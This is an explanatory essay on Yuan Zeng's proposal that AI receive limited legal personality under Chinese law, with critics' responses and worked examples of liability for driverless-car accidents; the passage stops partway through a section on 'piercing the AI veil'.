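# Yuan Zeng on AI legal personality and liability for generative AI

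## Yuan Zeng and the question of who counts as a person in Chinese law

Yuan Zeng (袁曾) is a Chinese law scholar who argues that AI systems should have limited legal personality. The law would treat an AI as a person, but with narrower rights than a human and less capacity to bear liability for harm. When an AI causes harm, Yuan argues, courts should look past its legal personality to the people responsible, a rule he calls "piercing the AI veil" after a similar rule for companies.

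Yuan (the surname) moved into technology law from other legal fields. The author note to his *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (2020) gives his fields as civil, commercial and maritime law. At the time, he had a doctorate in law, a postdoctoral post at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and part-time research posts at Sun Yat-sen University's law school and a marine science laboratory in Zhuhai. The note to his *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (2024) lists him as an associate research fellow at Shanghai University Law School, working on digital law and international law. He was still affiliated with the Zhuhai laboratory and had also become affiliated with a research base of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body.

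His argument runs through five articles:

- **2017.** *人工智能有限法律人格审视* (An examination of AI's limited legal personality), *Oriental Law* (东方法学), no. 5. The original proposal.
- **2019.** *无人驾驶汽车侵权责任的链式分配机制* (A chain mechanism for allocating tort liability for driverless cars), *Oriental Law*. On dividing liability among those who make and use the car.
- **2020.** *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (Revisiting the legal personality of AI from the functional perspective), *Journal of Shanghai University (Social Sciences Edition)*, vol. 37, no. 1. On personality as a device for solving practical problems.
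- **2023.** *生成式人工智能的责任能力研究* (A study of the liability capacity of generative AI), *Oriental Law*. On whether systems such as ChatGPT can answer for harm.
- **2024.** *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (The legal response to governing generative AI), *Journal of Shanghai University (Social Sciences Edition)*, vol. 41, no. 1. On the duties of the people and companies behind the systems.

Although the 2020 article was printed later, Yuan submitted a version of it in October 2018, before the driverless-car article came out.

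### Who can be a subject

In Chinese law, a civil subject (民事主体) is anyone who can own property, make a contract or go to court. Nearly everything else the law deals with is an object. Subjects own and sell objects, and often have to pay for the damage those objects cause. Dogs and lorries are objects, and under current Chinese law so are AI systems, even those that converse fluently.

The Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021, recognises three kinds of civil subject: natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. Lawmakers adopted the same three in March 2017, in a statute that later became the Code's opening book, so the list has stayed the same throughout Yuan's work on the question.

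Natural persons are human beings. They have this status from birth to death, and nobody has to pass a test of intelligence or wealth to get it. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022), in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, a proposal for fitting AI into private law, trace this to the idea that people are of equal worth. That idea led modern legislators to separate human beings' personality from their property.

A legal person (法人) is an organisation that the law treats as a single subject, separate from its members. Companies are the most familiar example, but foundations and government bodies can be legal persons too. According to Wang and Wang, the law grants organisations this status because it makes trade easier and safer, which has little to do with moral worth. Property matters so much because whoever deals with an organisation wants to know that it can pay.

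Suppose two friends set up a company to make delivery robots. Once they register it and pay in their money, that money belongs to the company. The company rents a workshop and signs contracts in its own name, but it can act only through people who follow set procedures. If it runs up debts it cannot pay, its creditors can take everything it owns, but ordinarily nothing from the friends beyond what they agreed to invest. Lawyers call this barrier the corporate veil. If the friends abuse it, for instance by emptying the company's account to avoid its debts, a court can lift the veil and make them pay as well. Yuan adapts this image in the term "AI veil."

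Unincorporated organisations (非法人组织), such as partnerships and businesses with a single owner, are lower on the scale. They too can sign contracts and sue in their own names, but if their property does not cover what they owe, the owners must normally pay the rest themselves. Wang and Wang describe the veil here as only partial. Since the law already has subjects that are less than fully independent, they would create a "technical person" (技术人) for AI on the same pattern. Its owner would have to register it, and it could take part in property dealings but not in family relationships. Its owner or manager would pay whatever its own property did not cover.

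Wang and Wang concede that the comparison with companies is weak because people make a company's decisions, whereas an AI system acts through its algorithms. They therefore think it far-fetched to call an AI a legal person in the existing sense, and want a separate category. The comparison still shows that the law can make something other than a human being a legal subject when that serves a purpose, but it leaves open whether doing so for AI would serve one.

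### Rights, conduct and liability

Not every legal subject can do everything that other subjects can. Chinese civil lawyers distinguish several capacities, and a ten-year-old child is a good example of how they differ.

Capacity for rights (权利能力) is the ability to hold rights and owe duties. A child has it in full and can inherit a flat as an adult can. Capacity for conduct (行为能力) is the ability to change one's legal position by one's own acts, such as signing a contract. The Civil Code assigns this capacity mostly by age. Children under eight have none, and full capacity normally comes at eighteen. Those from eight to seventeen have limited capacity, so a ten-year-old can buy a notebook alone but cannot sell a flat. Adults who cannot understand their own acts have limited capacity or none.

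Liability capacity (责任能力) is the ability to answer for the harm one causes. If the child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents are liable as guardians, although compensation comes first from any property the child has. The Code defines the other two capacities but not this one, which is a scholars' term. Scholars disagree about whether it should depend on understanding what one does or on having the means to pay. The disagreement rarely matters much for a child, but it could decide the outcome for an AI, because a machine with an insurance policy or a fund attached to it might pass a test of means while failing any test of understanding.

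A company has none of these gaps. It gains its capacity for rights and its capacity for conduct together when it comes into existence, loses them together when it ends, and is liable with all its property.

Yuan's limited personality would put AI closer to a child than to a company, as a subject with restricted rights and a restricted ability to bear liability. Other scholars have also tried to grade AI by human legal capacity. Fu Shuju (2023), in *生成式人工智能视域下的人权*, an article on generative AI and human rights, judges that such systems think far better than people with no capacity for conduct, have reached the level of people with limited capacity, and are approaching full capacity. That was a bold reading of the ChatGPT of early 2023. A larger difficulty is that, according to the same article, ChatGPT has no moral sense and cannot judge moral or legal risks, so it cannot answer for them. An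 AI might therefore have a high capacity for conduct but a low capacity to bear liability, and more intelligence alone would not obviously close the gap.

Two ordinary rules already cover much of the harm that machines cause, without treating the machine as a person. Under fault liability, a defendant pays only if they caused the harm by acting wrongly, for example carelessly. Under product liability, the producer or seller pays when a defect causes harm, even if the producer took care. If one of the friends' delivery robots knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian might sue whoever was running the robot for failing to supervise it, or the company for making a defective robot.

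A robot that learns from data may do something that no one programmed, so the pedestrian will find it hard to prove which design choice, if any, was the defect. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2021), writing on AI and tort law, treat this as a reason to reform product liability. They would shift the burden of proof for design defects, add a code of ethics to the standards courts use to recognise a defect, and eventually make the designer liable without fault. The AI would remain a legal object under these reforms, so anyone who proposes legal personality to close gaps in liability has to explain what it would add to them.

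### Why the question arose in 2017

The Chinese government gave lawyers a direct prompt in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). The plan is mainly an industrial strategy. In it, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to build an early lead. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published its English *Full Translation* (2017) within two weeks.

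The plan's legal tasks included clarifying AI's "legal subject" and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. Guo Shaofei (2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论* (On the "electronic person" as a legal subject), quotes this passage near the start of an argument that AI should be a subject in its own right. But the phrase 人工智能法律主体 is ambiguous. It can mean AI as a legal subject, but it can equally mean the legal subjects involved in AI, such as the people and companies who hold the rights and bear the duties. On the second reading, the State Council was asking who should answer for AI and had not suggested that AI might answer for itself. On either reading, the plan is a policy document, so it gave scholars a reason to take up the question but did not change the legal status of any machine.

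Events abroad supplied the examples. Guo lists four:

- In November 2010 Paro, a Japanese robot in the shape of a baby seal that keeps old people company, received an entry in a household register, with its inventor down as its father.
- In February 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Google that the software of its self-driving car could count as the "driver" under federal law.
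- In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and civil law. Among the options that it wanted explored was a special status, in the long run, for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" who would have to make good the damage they caused.
- In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a talking robot called Sophia a citizen.

Guo takes these as practical support for making AI a legal subject, while conceding that such steps were rare and some were only suggestions. The support is weaker than it looks. The American letter concerned the meaning of "driver" in vehicle safety standards, not who pays after a crash. The register entry and the citizenship were symbolic, and each concerned a single robot. Only the European resolution tied personality to compensation, as Yuan does, and it proposed this as one possibility to study.

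The timing also mattered within China, which was then writing its Civil Code. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (New challenges to civil law scholarship in the age of AI), urged the drafters to respond to AI and to leave room in the law for new technology. Wang, one of the country's best-known civil lawyers, named privacy and other rights of personality, data, intellectual property and tort liability as areas that needed adjustment. (Rights of personality, such as privacy and reputation, are rights that a person has, and are distinct from legal personality, the status of being a person.) The debate also reached the newspapers. In November 2017 China Daily (2017), the state-owned English-language paper, ran an opinion piece that put AI's standing as a civil subject first among the legal problems the technology raised. The piece presented the question as whether a robot was a "machine"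 or a "human being", a choice that leaves out companies, which are legal persons without being human.

The National People's Congress passed the Code in May 2020. It kept the three kinds of subject and added none for AI.

### The three camps

By then scholars had split into camps, which Fu calls by their usual names. Under the tool theory (工具说), AI is an instrument of the people who make and use it, and so an object. Under the independent-subject theory (独立主体说), AI would be a full subject. Yuan supports the limited-personality theory (有限人格说), which falls between the two.

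Among scholars who class AI as an object, Wang and Wang find some who compare it to a tool, some who compare it to an animal, and some who treat it as a product. Those in the middle liken AI to an agent acting for a principal or to a company, or call it an "electronic person". Scholars also classify limited personality differently. Yuan presents it as a compromise between denying AI personality and affirming it, while Guo recognises only two categories, object and subject, and puts Yuan's 2017 article under subject. Guo has a point, since an AI with limited personality is still a subject, and anyone who thinks that only human beings and their organisations can be subjects will reject limited personality as well as full personality.

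Many Chinese scholars reject personhood for AI. Yang Lixin and Mehrnoush Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, argue that robots lack the biological elements of real personhood. Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, takes as a premise that generative AI is not a civil subject and concludes that the company providing the service is responsible for the harm. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, criticize both sides of the debate for arguing mostly about usefulness and technical fact and neglecting what makes something a subject. They conclude that generative AI cannot be one.

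The legislature may yet have to take a position. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that by June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting a law.

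## The 2017 proposal for limited legal personality and its critics

Yuan originally proposed limited legal personality for AI in the 2017 article *人工智能有限法律人格审视*. Sun Zhanli summarizes the argument in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018), a survey of the debate over robots' legal personality. According to Sun's summary, Yuan argues that AI has an independent and autonomous capacity for conduct, so it qualifies to hold rights and bear duties and should have legal personality. But because AI can bear the consequences of its conduct only to a limited extent, Yuan concludes that its personality is also limited and that the law needs special rules for it, including a separate scheme of tort liability.

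Yuan wants lawmakers to settle the principle for attributing responsibility when AI causes harm, make liability insurance compulsory, and build a system of supervision that puts people first. He also wants them to speed up work on an "AI Development Law". His aim is to let AI develop under human control.

Yuan distinguishes AI from a tool such as a hammer by claiming that AI has the capacity for conduct. Sun reports this claim without the evidence for it. Capacity for conduct is a legal status, and a child does not gain it through cleverness alone. Likewise, a machine's ability to act without instructions does not by itself show why the law should give it that status.

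A second difficulty concerns liability. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格* (On the fictional legal personality of AI), quote Yuan's article for the basic attributes of a legal subject: it holds rights, bears duties, and has the capacity for conduct and liability capacity. They treat liability capacity as the decisive condition, but Yuan finds AI weak in it. The two positions are compatible only if liability capacity comes in degrees and something can make up for what AI lacks. Insurance could do that if liability capacity depends on the means to pay. Compulsory insurance would then be part of what qualifies AI as a legal subject, and Yuan's proposal would be hard to defend without it.

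### Rival proposals in 2018

Yuan's adjective describes how much personality AI should have. Several scholars who wrote the following year wanted to say what kind it was.

Guo proposed the "electronic person", meaning any machine or system built with electronic technology that is autonomous and shows features of human intelligence. A cash machine doesn't qualify because it can only follow steps that people have fixed in advance. Guo rejected the name "robot" because it would include factory arms with no intelligence and exclude software with no mechanical body, and "artificial person" because companies are already artificial persons. Guo argued that existing legal subjects rest on a form of being, capacity and morality, and that AI has all three. Guo conceded that AI was still well short of human intelligence overall, but thought that even weak AI could judge and decide for itself within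 a set framework.

Yang and Zhang object to the word "limited" because it suggests that lawmakers could give AI a reduced version of the personality of a human or a company. They think AI should rank below both, since people made it to serve them. They would therefore create a separate "fictional" personality, using the same technique of legal fiction that, on one old theory, produced the company. They also start from a gap in the law. On their account, a program issued a death threat at an American fashion show, and the programmer went free because he had not known what it would do, which left nobody responsible. The example fits their proposal poorly, because making the program a person would have given the police a culprit without giving anyone a remedy.

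Their scheme is far more detailed than the programme Sun attributes to Yuan. They would add "except AI" to the civil statute's rule that all civil subjects are equal. Manufacturers would register each AI with a public authority, much as founders register a company, and receive a certificate with a unique number like that on an identity card. The certificate would state what the AI could be used for and name the people responsible for making it. Each of them would answer for the conduct resulting from their own stage of the work.

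Yang and Zhang propose that an AI that causes harm should bear the first part of the liability by stopping the harmful conduct, and that the people behind it should bear the rest. For harm that an AI causes by its own decision, they draw on feudal penal law, which relied on corporal punishment because so many offenders owned nothing. The equivalent punishments for an AI would be a forced change to its program, the removal of a function or, at worst, scrapping. The humans it was working for would pay the compensation, as an employer pays for harm caused by an employee.

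Registration is the most useful part of the 2017 proposal, and it does not require legal personality. Cars have number plates and ownership records but are still objects. Corporal punishment does not require personality either, since a court can order an owner to switch a machine off.

Sun would wait to give AI legal personality. He regards early AI as a tool and argues that a robot must have autonomous consciousness and be able to express its will before it can have personality. He expects the law to treat AI as a tool at first, and later to make its status depend on whether civil subjects control it. He draws this test from the intellectual property scholar Wu Handong, who wrote that robots under the control of civil subjects do not qualify for independent status. Sun infers that a robot outside such control might. Fictional personality would come last, perhaps with strong AI. Before then,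 robots might hold particular rights such as copyright, with the benefits in effect going to the public. Yang and Zhang would instead give AI personality immediately but deny it copyright, because they hold that whatever it produces must benefit humans.

Sun and Yuan differ partly on timing. Yuan holds that AI already has the autonomy that matters, while Sun thinks the conditions for legislation are not yet in place. Sun's test would keep the law from granting personality too early, but a court applying it would have little evidence to use, because consciousness is much harder to establish than conduct.

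### Can a robot have a will?

Feng Jie (2019) gives the fullest argument against AI personality in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (A jurisprudential reflection on the status of AI as a legal subject). Feng published the article in *Oriental Law*, where Yuan's had also appeared, and cites Yuan as a supporter of AI personality who makes its limits explicit.

Feng Jie sets two conditions for being a person in law. The normative condition is that there must be reason for the law to qualify the entity to hold rights and bear duties. The factual condition is that the entity must have the will to exercise them. Someone with a right has to know of it and choose whether to use it, and someone with a duty has to know of it, foresee what will follow from a breach, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. The factual condition comes first, but meeting it is not enough, since slaves had wills and the law still did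 not treat them as persons.

Feng Jie argues that a company, though it has no mind, meets the requirement of a will through attribution (归入). A company's charter specifies who may act for it, and when those people act as the charter provides, the law counts their acts as the company's. The will behind those acts is the real will of human beings. The company meets the normative condition because treating it as one subject is convenient and, above all, because doing so creates a separate fund of property for its debts.

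Feng Jie thinks the rules a robot follows are like those a chimpanzee learns, in that some actions lead in fact to permission and others to punishment. A chimpanzee that is hit for taking another's banana stops taking bananas, but it hasn't learned that it *ought* not to steal. Similarly, a system that assists judges can find earlier cases with matching features but cannot understand why like cases deserve like treatment. There is also no human whose acts count as the robot's own, and the robot's acts are instead attributed to the people behind it.

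This also explains why Feng Jie rejects any halfway status. Something either is a legal subject or isn't, though some subjects have more rights than others. A company has fewer rights than a human being, but it had to qualify as a subject first. Yuan must therefore show that AI qualifies, even if its personality would be limited.

That is a good argument against treating "limited" as a compromise, but the entry requirement has problems too. A newborn has no grasp of duties but is still a full legal subject. A guardian acts for the child, and the law could in principle appoint someone to act for an AI. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, a later article that continues the fictional approach, proposes rules that include such a supervisor. Feng Jie could reply that babies count because law exists for human beings, but that would base legal personality on whose interests the law serves rather than on having a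 will. The factual claims are also dated. Language models now explain at length why like cases deserve like treatment, so the objection has to be that they do so without understanding, which is much harder to prove.

Opponents of AI personality disagree about companies. Liu Lianjun, in *人工智能法律主體論的法理反思*, argues that a company has an independent will and exists for its own purposes, while AI lacks a will in the psychological sense. But a company has no psychology either, and if its will can consist in something else, such as its procedures for making decisions, a supporter of AI personality could ask why a machine's cannot.

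### The charge of false problems

Liu Yanhong (2019), a criminal lawyer, attacked the debate itself in the next issue of *Oriental Law*. *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* accuses China's AI law scholars of abandoning common sense. It does not name Yuan, and its main targets are scholars who would hold machines criminally responsible, but it also calls proposals for AI personality an extreme case of policy advice replacing legal doctrine.

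Some of the charges are hard to dispute. Scholars had written about theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China's first cash machine went into service in 1987. They had cited a worker's death at a Volkswagen factory in 2015 as a killing by AI, but the machine was ordinary automatic equipment. They had also treated Sophia's Saudi citizenship, a publicity stunt, as a challenge to legal theory.

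Other points bear directly on Yuan's proposal. If AI held copyright, could it sue a developer who took credit for its work? Would engineers need its consent to change its code, and could anyone still own it? Scholars who grant AI personality have to answer such questions, and Liu Yanhong thinks most had not tried. The article also points out that repair shops already delete data and replace programs every day without first finding the device guilty of a crime. This is an objection to Yang and Zhang's corporal punishment for AI as well.

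The charge is weakest on compensation, because people injured by machines that learn need someone to pay them, whatever scholars think of Sophia. Liu Yanhong also compares making rules for strong AI to making rules for aliens, since nobody knows when either will arrive. That would be a fair objection to a statute, but Sun had already argued that it was too early to legislate and that research could still help with existing legal problems.

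### If a human pays in the end

The most serious objection to Yuan's proposal is that legal personality for robots is superfluous, because a human being ends up paying however a robot bears liability. Zheng Ge made this argument in a 2017 article, which Sun summarises. Yang and Zhang reply that a company's liability also falls mainly on human beings in the end, and nobody thinks corporate personality is meaningless.

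The reply is fair but incomplete, because corporate personality also changes which creditors can claim which property. Feng Jie explains that it shields the investors, gives the company's creditors first claim on its property, and stops the investors' own creditors from withdrawing that property. An AI's personality would have to do something comparable, and Feng Jie goes through the ways of paying compensation to show that it would not. If owners, makers or users pay, the robot is their tool. If they set up a compensation fund, the fund itself can be a legal person. If they buy compulsory insurance, the robot is like an insured car or pet. Liu Yanhong likewise regards insurance and funds as forms of human liability.

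Shi Guanbin (2019) offers the best answer to the critics in *人工智能民事主体资格论* (On the civil subject status of AI), which lists Yuan among those who would give AI limited personality. Shi finds no barrier in principle to doing so. He answers critics who say that a legal subject needs human intelligence and spirit by pointing out that the law recognises people who have no capacity for conduct. Others fear that AI personality would degrade human beings, and Shi replies that companies have always been tools for making money and have degraded nobody.

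In Shi's new proposal on property, compulsory insurance counts as the AI's starting assets, comparable to a company's registered capital. The robot would be a legal subject but still someone's property. Its owner would hold its earnings and could spend them, but if the robot caused harm, the earnings held for it could be used to compensate the victim. The insurance would pay first, to protect the owner's investment. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If no insurer would cover it, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil life, and an owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

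Suppose a delivery robot is insured for one million yuan and has earned 200,000, which its owner still holds. It injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to 1.5 million. The insurer pays one million and the earnings provide another 200,000. The pedestrian is left 300,000 short, because the robot has no other assets and Shi makes the owner jointly liable only when the robot is uninsured. The pedestrian might still have a claim against the manufacturer if the robot was defective, since Shi's earlier article on copyright in robots' works, *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018), presented the insurance scheme as an addition to product liability. If the robot were an object and its owner were liable for the accident, the insurance would still pay one million and the owner would owe the remaining 500,000.

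Personality therefore does make a difference here, and it benefits the owner. Feng Jie illustrates the danger with a man whose dog has bitten a passer-by. The man sets aside a sum as the dog's "own" property and tells the victim that nothing more is available. Feng Jie calls this absurd, and a way to avoid paying in full. Defenders of limited liability for companies would answer that it encourages investment, and the same might be true for robots. But that argument concerns industrial policy and gives victims no reason to want AI personality.

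Victims might gain from AI personality when the person supervising the AI took proper care, nobody else who dealt with it caused the accident, and the product had no defect. John Frank Weaver (2019), an American lawyer, considers this situation in *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, a Chinese translation of part of his book on robots and the law. He thinks the best course is then to make the AI itself liable and pay the victim from insurance or a reserve fund. This matters for Yuan because he asks for *liability* insurance, which ordinarily pays only when somebody is liable, and an AI with personality could be the liable party. But a legislature could get the victim the same money by making the owner liable without fault, or by requiring the insurer to pay regardless of who was to blame. Either alternative would need less new law than personality.

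Given such alternatives, it seems right to ask supporters to make the case for legal personality. In an article on the assets behind liability for self-driving cars, published in the Waseda University journal *比較法学*, Feng Jue puts the burden of proof on those who would give robots personality as a practical device, and opposes the idea on grounds related to those assets.

Shi does not claim to have met that burden. In 2019, Shi saw no urgent need for AI personality because existing law was still adequate. Courts can protect works made with AI by treating them as indirect creations of the machine's owner, and product liability or special insurance can deal with driverless cars. Shi left it to legislators to decide whether AI personality would one day serve human interests better.

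## Driverless cars and the functional case for personality, 2019 to 2020

Road accidents are a demanding test for Yuan's proposal because China already has detailed rules on who pays for them. In his 2019 paper *无人驾驶汽车侵权责任的链式分配机制*, he proposed a special mechanism for driverless cars. As the title indicates, he wants the law to divide liability for a crash along a chain (链式分配) of those who make and use the car.

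A chain could work in two ways. The victim might claim everything from the nearest link, such as the owner, who would then try to recover it from the maker. Or each link might owe the victim a share from the start. If the maker is bankrupt or nobody can prove a defect, the loss falls on the owner under the first design and on the victim under the second. The title does not show which design Yuan had in mind, what shares he would set or what each party would have to prove. Existing Chinese law and two rival schemes of the same year show the consequences of those choices.

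Traffic law usually holds a careless driver liable, which is difficult when an algorithm does the driving. In a car with "Level 3" automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over when it cannot continue. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. If a Level 4 car hits someone, there was no driver who could have been careless, and any mistake lies in software that several companies may have written and updated.

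### The chain in existing law

Shen Jianbo (2024), in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, explains how Chinese courts divide the cost of an ordinary accident, as a step towards asking whether the same rules suit automated cars. The insurer pays first, up to the limit of the compulsory policy. For the rest, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law separates collisions between motor vehicles from collisions with people on foot or on bicycles. Between motor vehicles, fault decides, and if both drivers were at fault they share the loss in proportion. When a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian, the rules are stricter:

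- If the pedestrian did nothing wrong, the vehicle's side pays.
- If the pedestrian was partly to blame, the vehicle's side pays less.
- If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10%.
- If the pedestrian caused the collision on purpose, it pays nothing.

Most Chinese scholars and courts read this as liability without fault. The wording is awkward when neither side was at fault, since one rule makes the vehicle's side pay and another caps the payment at 10%. Driverless cars could make such cases common, because the owner may have had nothing to do with the crash.

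In practice, the traffic police report assigns each party full, main, equal or secondary responsibility, which corresponds to 100, 70, 50 or 30% of the loss. Judges usually follow the report but don't have to. In one case from Guangxi, the police held a motorcyclist and the student he hit equally responsible. The court put the main responsibility on the motorcyclist, reasoning that a motor vehicle has an advantage over a pedestrian and its rider must take more care.

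Courts already look beyond the driver when they assign liability. A man in Guangxi left his car and its keys at home when he went to work in another province, and his brother killed someone while driving it. The court held the brother liable as the user, but it also made the owner pay 30% of what the insurance did not cover because he had not looked after the car properly.

Makers and sellers can be held liable under product liability law, but the victim must prove a defect, the harm and the causal link between them. A maker can be liable even if its product meets an official standard. Shen reports that courts in Henan and Shaanxi each found a firework defective after it flew sideways and destroyed someone's eye, although samples of the producer's fireworks had passed inspection. By the same reasoning, a driverless car could pass every test and still be defective.

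The closest case to a chain comes from Huzhou, in Zhejiang. A man riding an electric bicycle hit a pedestrian. The bicycle was so fast and heavy that experts classed it as a motor vehicle, though its manual described it as a non-motor one. The court made the rider pay 80% and the manufacturer 20%. Shen concludes that a victim in this position may sue either of them or ask the court to hold both jointly liable. Victims still mostly pursue the driver, because a police report is much easier to get than proof of a defect.

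Shenzhen later adapted these rules for automated cars. If the car has a driver, the driver pays the vehicle's share of the loss. If it has none, the owner and the manager pay, and they can recover the money from the maker or seller if the car was defective. Shen finds the city's reasons for choosing these people inadequate. There is a practical case for the choice, since an owner is easy to identify and a pedestrian cannot examine the software, but it makes the owner's ability to recover the money from the maker very important.

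That recovery could easily fail. A producer escapes product liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, or that nobody could have discovered it with the science of the time. The producer could raise both defences when a car receives new software after its sale. The product liability reforms that Ning and Li propose would help the owner but would not by themselves remove these defences. Shi (2026) returned to the "practical dilemmas" of self-driving liability in *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任的承担*, seven years after judging that existing law was adequate.

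### Cars with money of their own

Two other articles from 2019 included the car itself among those who pay for accidents. Xu Zhongyuan (2019), in *论智能汽车侵权责任立法*, cited Yuan's 2017 proposal and proposed "instrumental personality" (工具性人格) for what Xu calls smart cars. Xu chose the name because cars at the time still needed a driver. As Feng Jue describes this approach, makers, developers and drivers would set up a fund for the car, and the car would pay for accidents out of it. Under this approach, personality is mainly a way to set money aside for accidents.

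*自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019), a study of tort liability for self-driving cars, goes further and gives the car independent legal personality. It appeared in the journal that later published Yuan's functional article. Under its proposal, when a private car causes harm, the car's insurance pays first. Above the insurance limit, the car counts as the "driver". The police assess its responsibility under the ordinary accident rules, and it pays from its own property. It can then claim against the designer, maker, seller or user. For cars in public use, the whole driverless transport industry pays jointly through a fund, although a particular company can still be liable.

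Unlike a driverless taxi, which might earn fares, a family car has no income, so somebody has to supply its property. Feng Jue thinks this is wasteful. Suppose one car in a thousand causes a loss of one million yuan each year. An insurer can cover the loss by collecting 1,000 yuan per car, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. If each car has its own fund instead, every fund must hold one million yuan, and 999 of them go unused that year. Smaller funds would leave less money idle but would not fully compensate the victim.

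Feng Jue rejects the comparison with companies for the same reason. A company pools scattered money and puts it to use, and the benefit to society can justify the inconvenience to the investors' creditors. Funds for individual cars split up money that an insurer or a fleet owner could hold together.

Some scholars prefer an older comparison with the Roman *peculium*, property that the head of a household gave a son or slave to trade with. The head of the household was liable for the resulting debts only up to the value of that property. The *peculium* shows that the law can attach a limited fund to someone without full legal independence. But Feng Jue points out that sons and slaves were people who could run a business, and that the *peculium* was meant for trading. A car's fund would mostly be held in case of an accident.

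The industry fund avoids leaving money idle in each car, but its needs would be hard to predict. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines from a fund, which it finances with a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. Serious reactions are rare and fairly evenly spread, so the fund's managers can predict how much money they will need. A software fault or a cyberattack could disable many cars in one area at once. Feng Jue therefore expects a fund for driverless cars to hold far too much money most of the time and far too little after such an event. Replacing liability with a fund too early would also relieve manufacturers of pressure to make their cars safer.

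American nuclear law shows one way to deal with sudden, very large losses. Each reactor carries commercial insurance ($450 million under the 2016 rules). A fund set up by the operators covers losses beyond that, and Congress decides what to do if the fund runs out. Feng Jue replies that reactors run in closed, controlled systems, while cars face unexpected situations on open roads. That is a good reason to expect more accidents from cars, but it doesn't show that a layered scheme would fail, and the 2019 proposal for an industry fund already leaves room for individual companies to be liable.

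### An illustrative crash

Suppose a privately owned Level 4 car, with nobody driving, hits a pedestrian who is not at fault. In this example, with invented figures, the loss is 900,000 yuan, of which insurance covers 200,000. If the law treats the car as a person, the car has 300,000 yuan of its own.

Under the independent-personality scheme, the insurer pays 200,000. The police find the car, as driver, fully responsible for the accident, so it owes the other 700,000. It pays 300,000, which is all it has, leaving the pedestrian 400,000 short. The car has a claim against the designer, maker, seller or user, but a right of recourse normally recovers only what the claimant has already paid. If the car gets its 300,000 back, it could pay the pedestrian again and claim again, but a direct claim by the pedestrian against the maker would be simpler.

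Under Yuan's principles, the insurer again covers 200,000 through the compulsory insurance he has wanted since 2017. Piercing the veil then leaves the car's makers and users to divide the remaining 700,000. If a court borrowed the Huzhou court's ratio, which is not Yuan's, the user would owe 560,000 and the manufacturer 140,000. That looks wrong for a driverless car, because the man in Huzhou was riding the bicycle, while this owner may have been asleep. Reversing the ratio would make the manufacturer owe 560,000, so how the loss is divided matters far more to the parties than the car's legal status does.

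Shenzhen's rule is less elegant but serves the pedestrian better. Assuming the court applies the rule for blameless pedestrians, the owner owes the whole 700,000, and it is up to the owner to pursue the manufacturer. If the owner can pay, the pedestrian gets the full 900,000 without proving anything about the software, and the car doesn't need legal personality.

### Personality as a practical device

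Yuan's broader defence of AI personality does not depend on cars. The functional article, which he submitted before the 2019 critics published, begins with practical disputes over the questions that widespread use of AI had raised about tort liability, capacity for rights and ownership of intellectual property. He thought the law could not answer these questions without deciding whether AI has personality and, if so, what kind.

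Yuan examines the history of how legal personality expanded and how lawmakers came to create artificial legal persons. He concludes that the law recognizes personality as a functional arrangement, to meet a practical need. He thinks neither fully denying nor fully accepting AI personality suits present needs, so he again recommends limited personality, along with wider changes to the law so that the technology and society develop together.

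Treating personality as a device that lawmakers use when it helps is a better starting point than AI's capacity for conduct, which is where Sun says the 2017 article began. It means Yuan no longer has to show that a machine has a will.

Others read the history in a similar way. *Beyond Personhood* traces legal personhood from the Roman idea of a fictional person to corporations, trusts and environmental entities, and finds that personality has served functional goals of governance and has not tracked moral agency. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) observes that arguments for AI personality are typically instrumental and compare AI with corporations. Yuan's argument is also instrumental and makes the same comparison.

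The history supports a functional account of personality better for companies than for people. A legal system may solve some practical problems when it stops treating slaves as property, but equal worth, the reason Wang and Wang give, better explains why it ought to do so. A functional account therefore needs an exception for human beings, the largest group of legal persons. Yuan could accept that exception and keep his argument, which requires only that lawmakers may create other legal persons for practical reasons.

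Even if the law can grant AI personality, it doesn't follow that it should. Feng Jue is willing to discuss personality in purely functional terms, and even says the discussion should leave out requirements that apply only to human beings. The decision then depends on benefits and drawbacks, and for cars with their own funds Feng Jue finds the benefits unclear and the drawbacks considerable. Yuan's approach requires him to show that limited personality compares better than the alternatives. It is not enough that it lies between two extremes, because denying AI personality and reforming product liability might meet the same needs with fewer drawbacks.

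### Piercing the veil first

The functional article also makes "piercing the AI veil" (穿透人工智能面纱) the first principle for attributing responsibility. The phrase alludes to company law, but the journal's English abstract drops the allusion and describes a doctrine that can "unveil the mysteries of AI liability".

Chinese courts pierce the corporate veil only as an exception, against investors whose abuse has seriously harmed the company's creditors. Even then, the company continues to exist, and the court disregards its legal separation from those investors only for the claim in question. If courts did this in every case, investors would have no limited liability.

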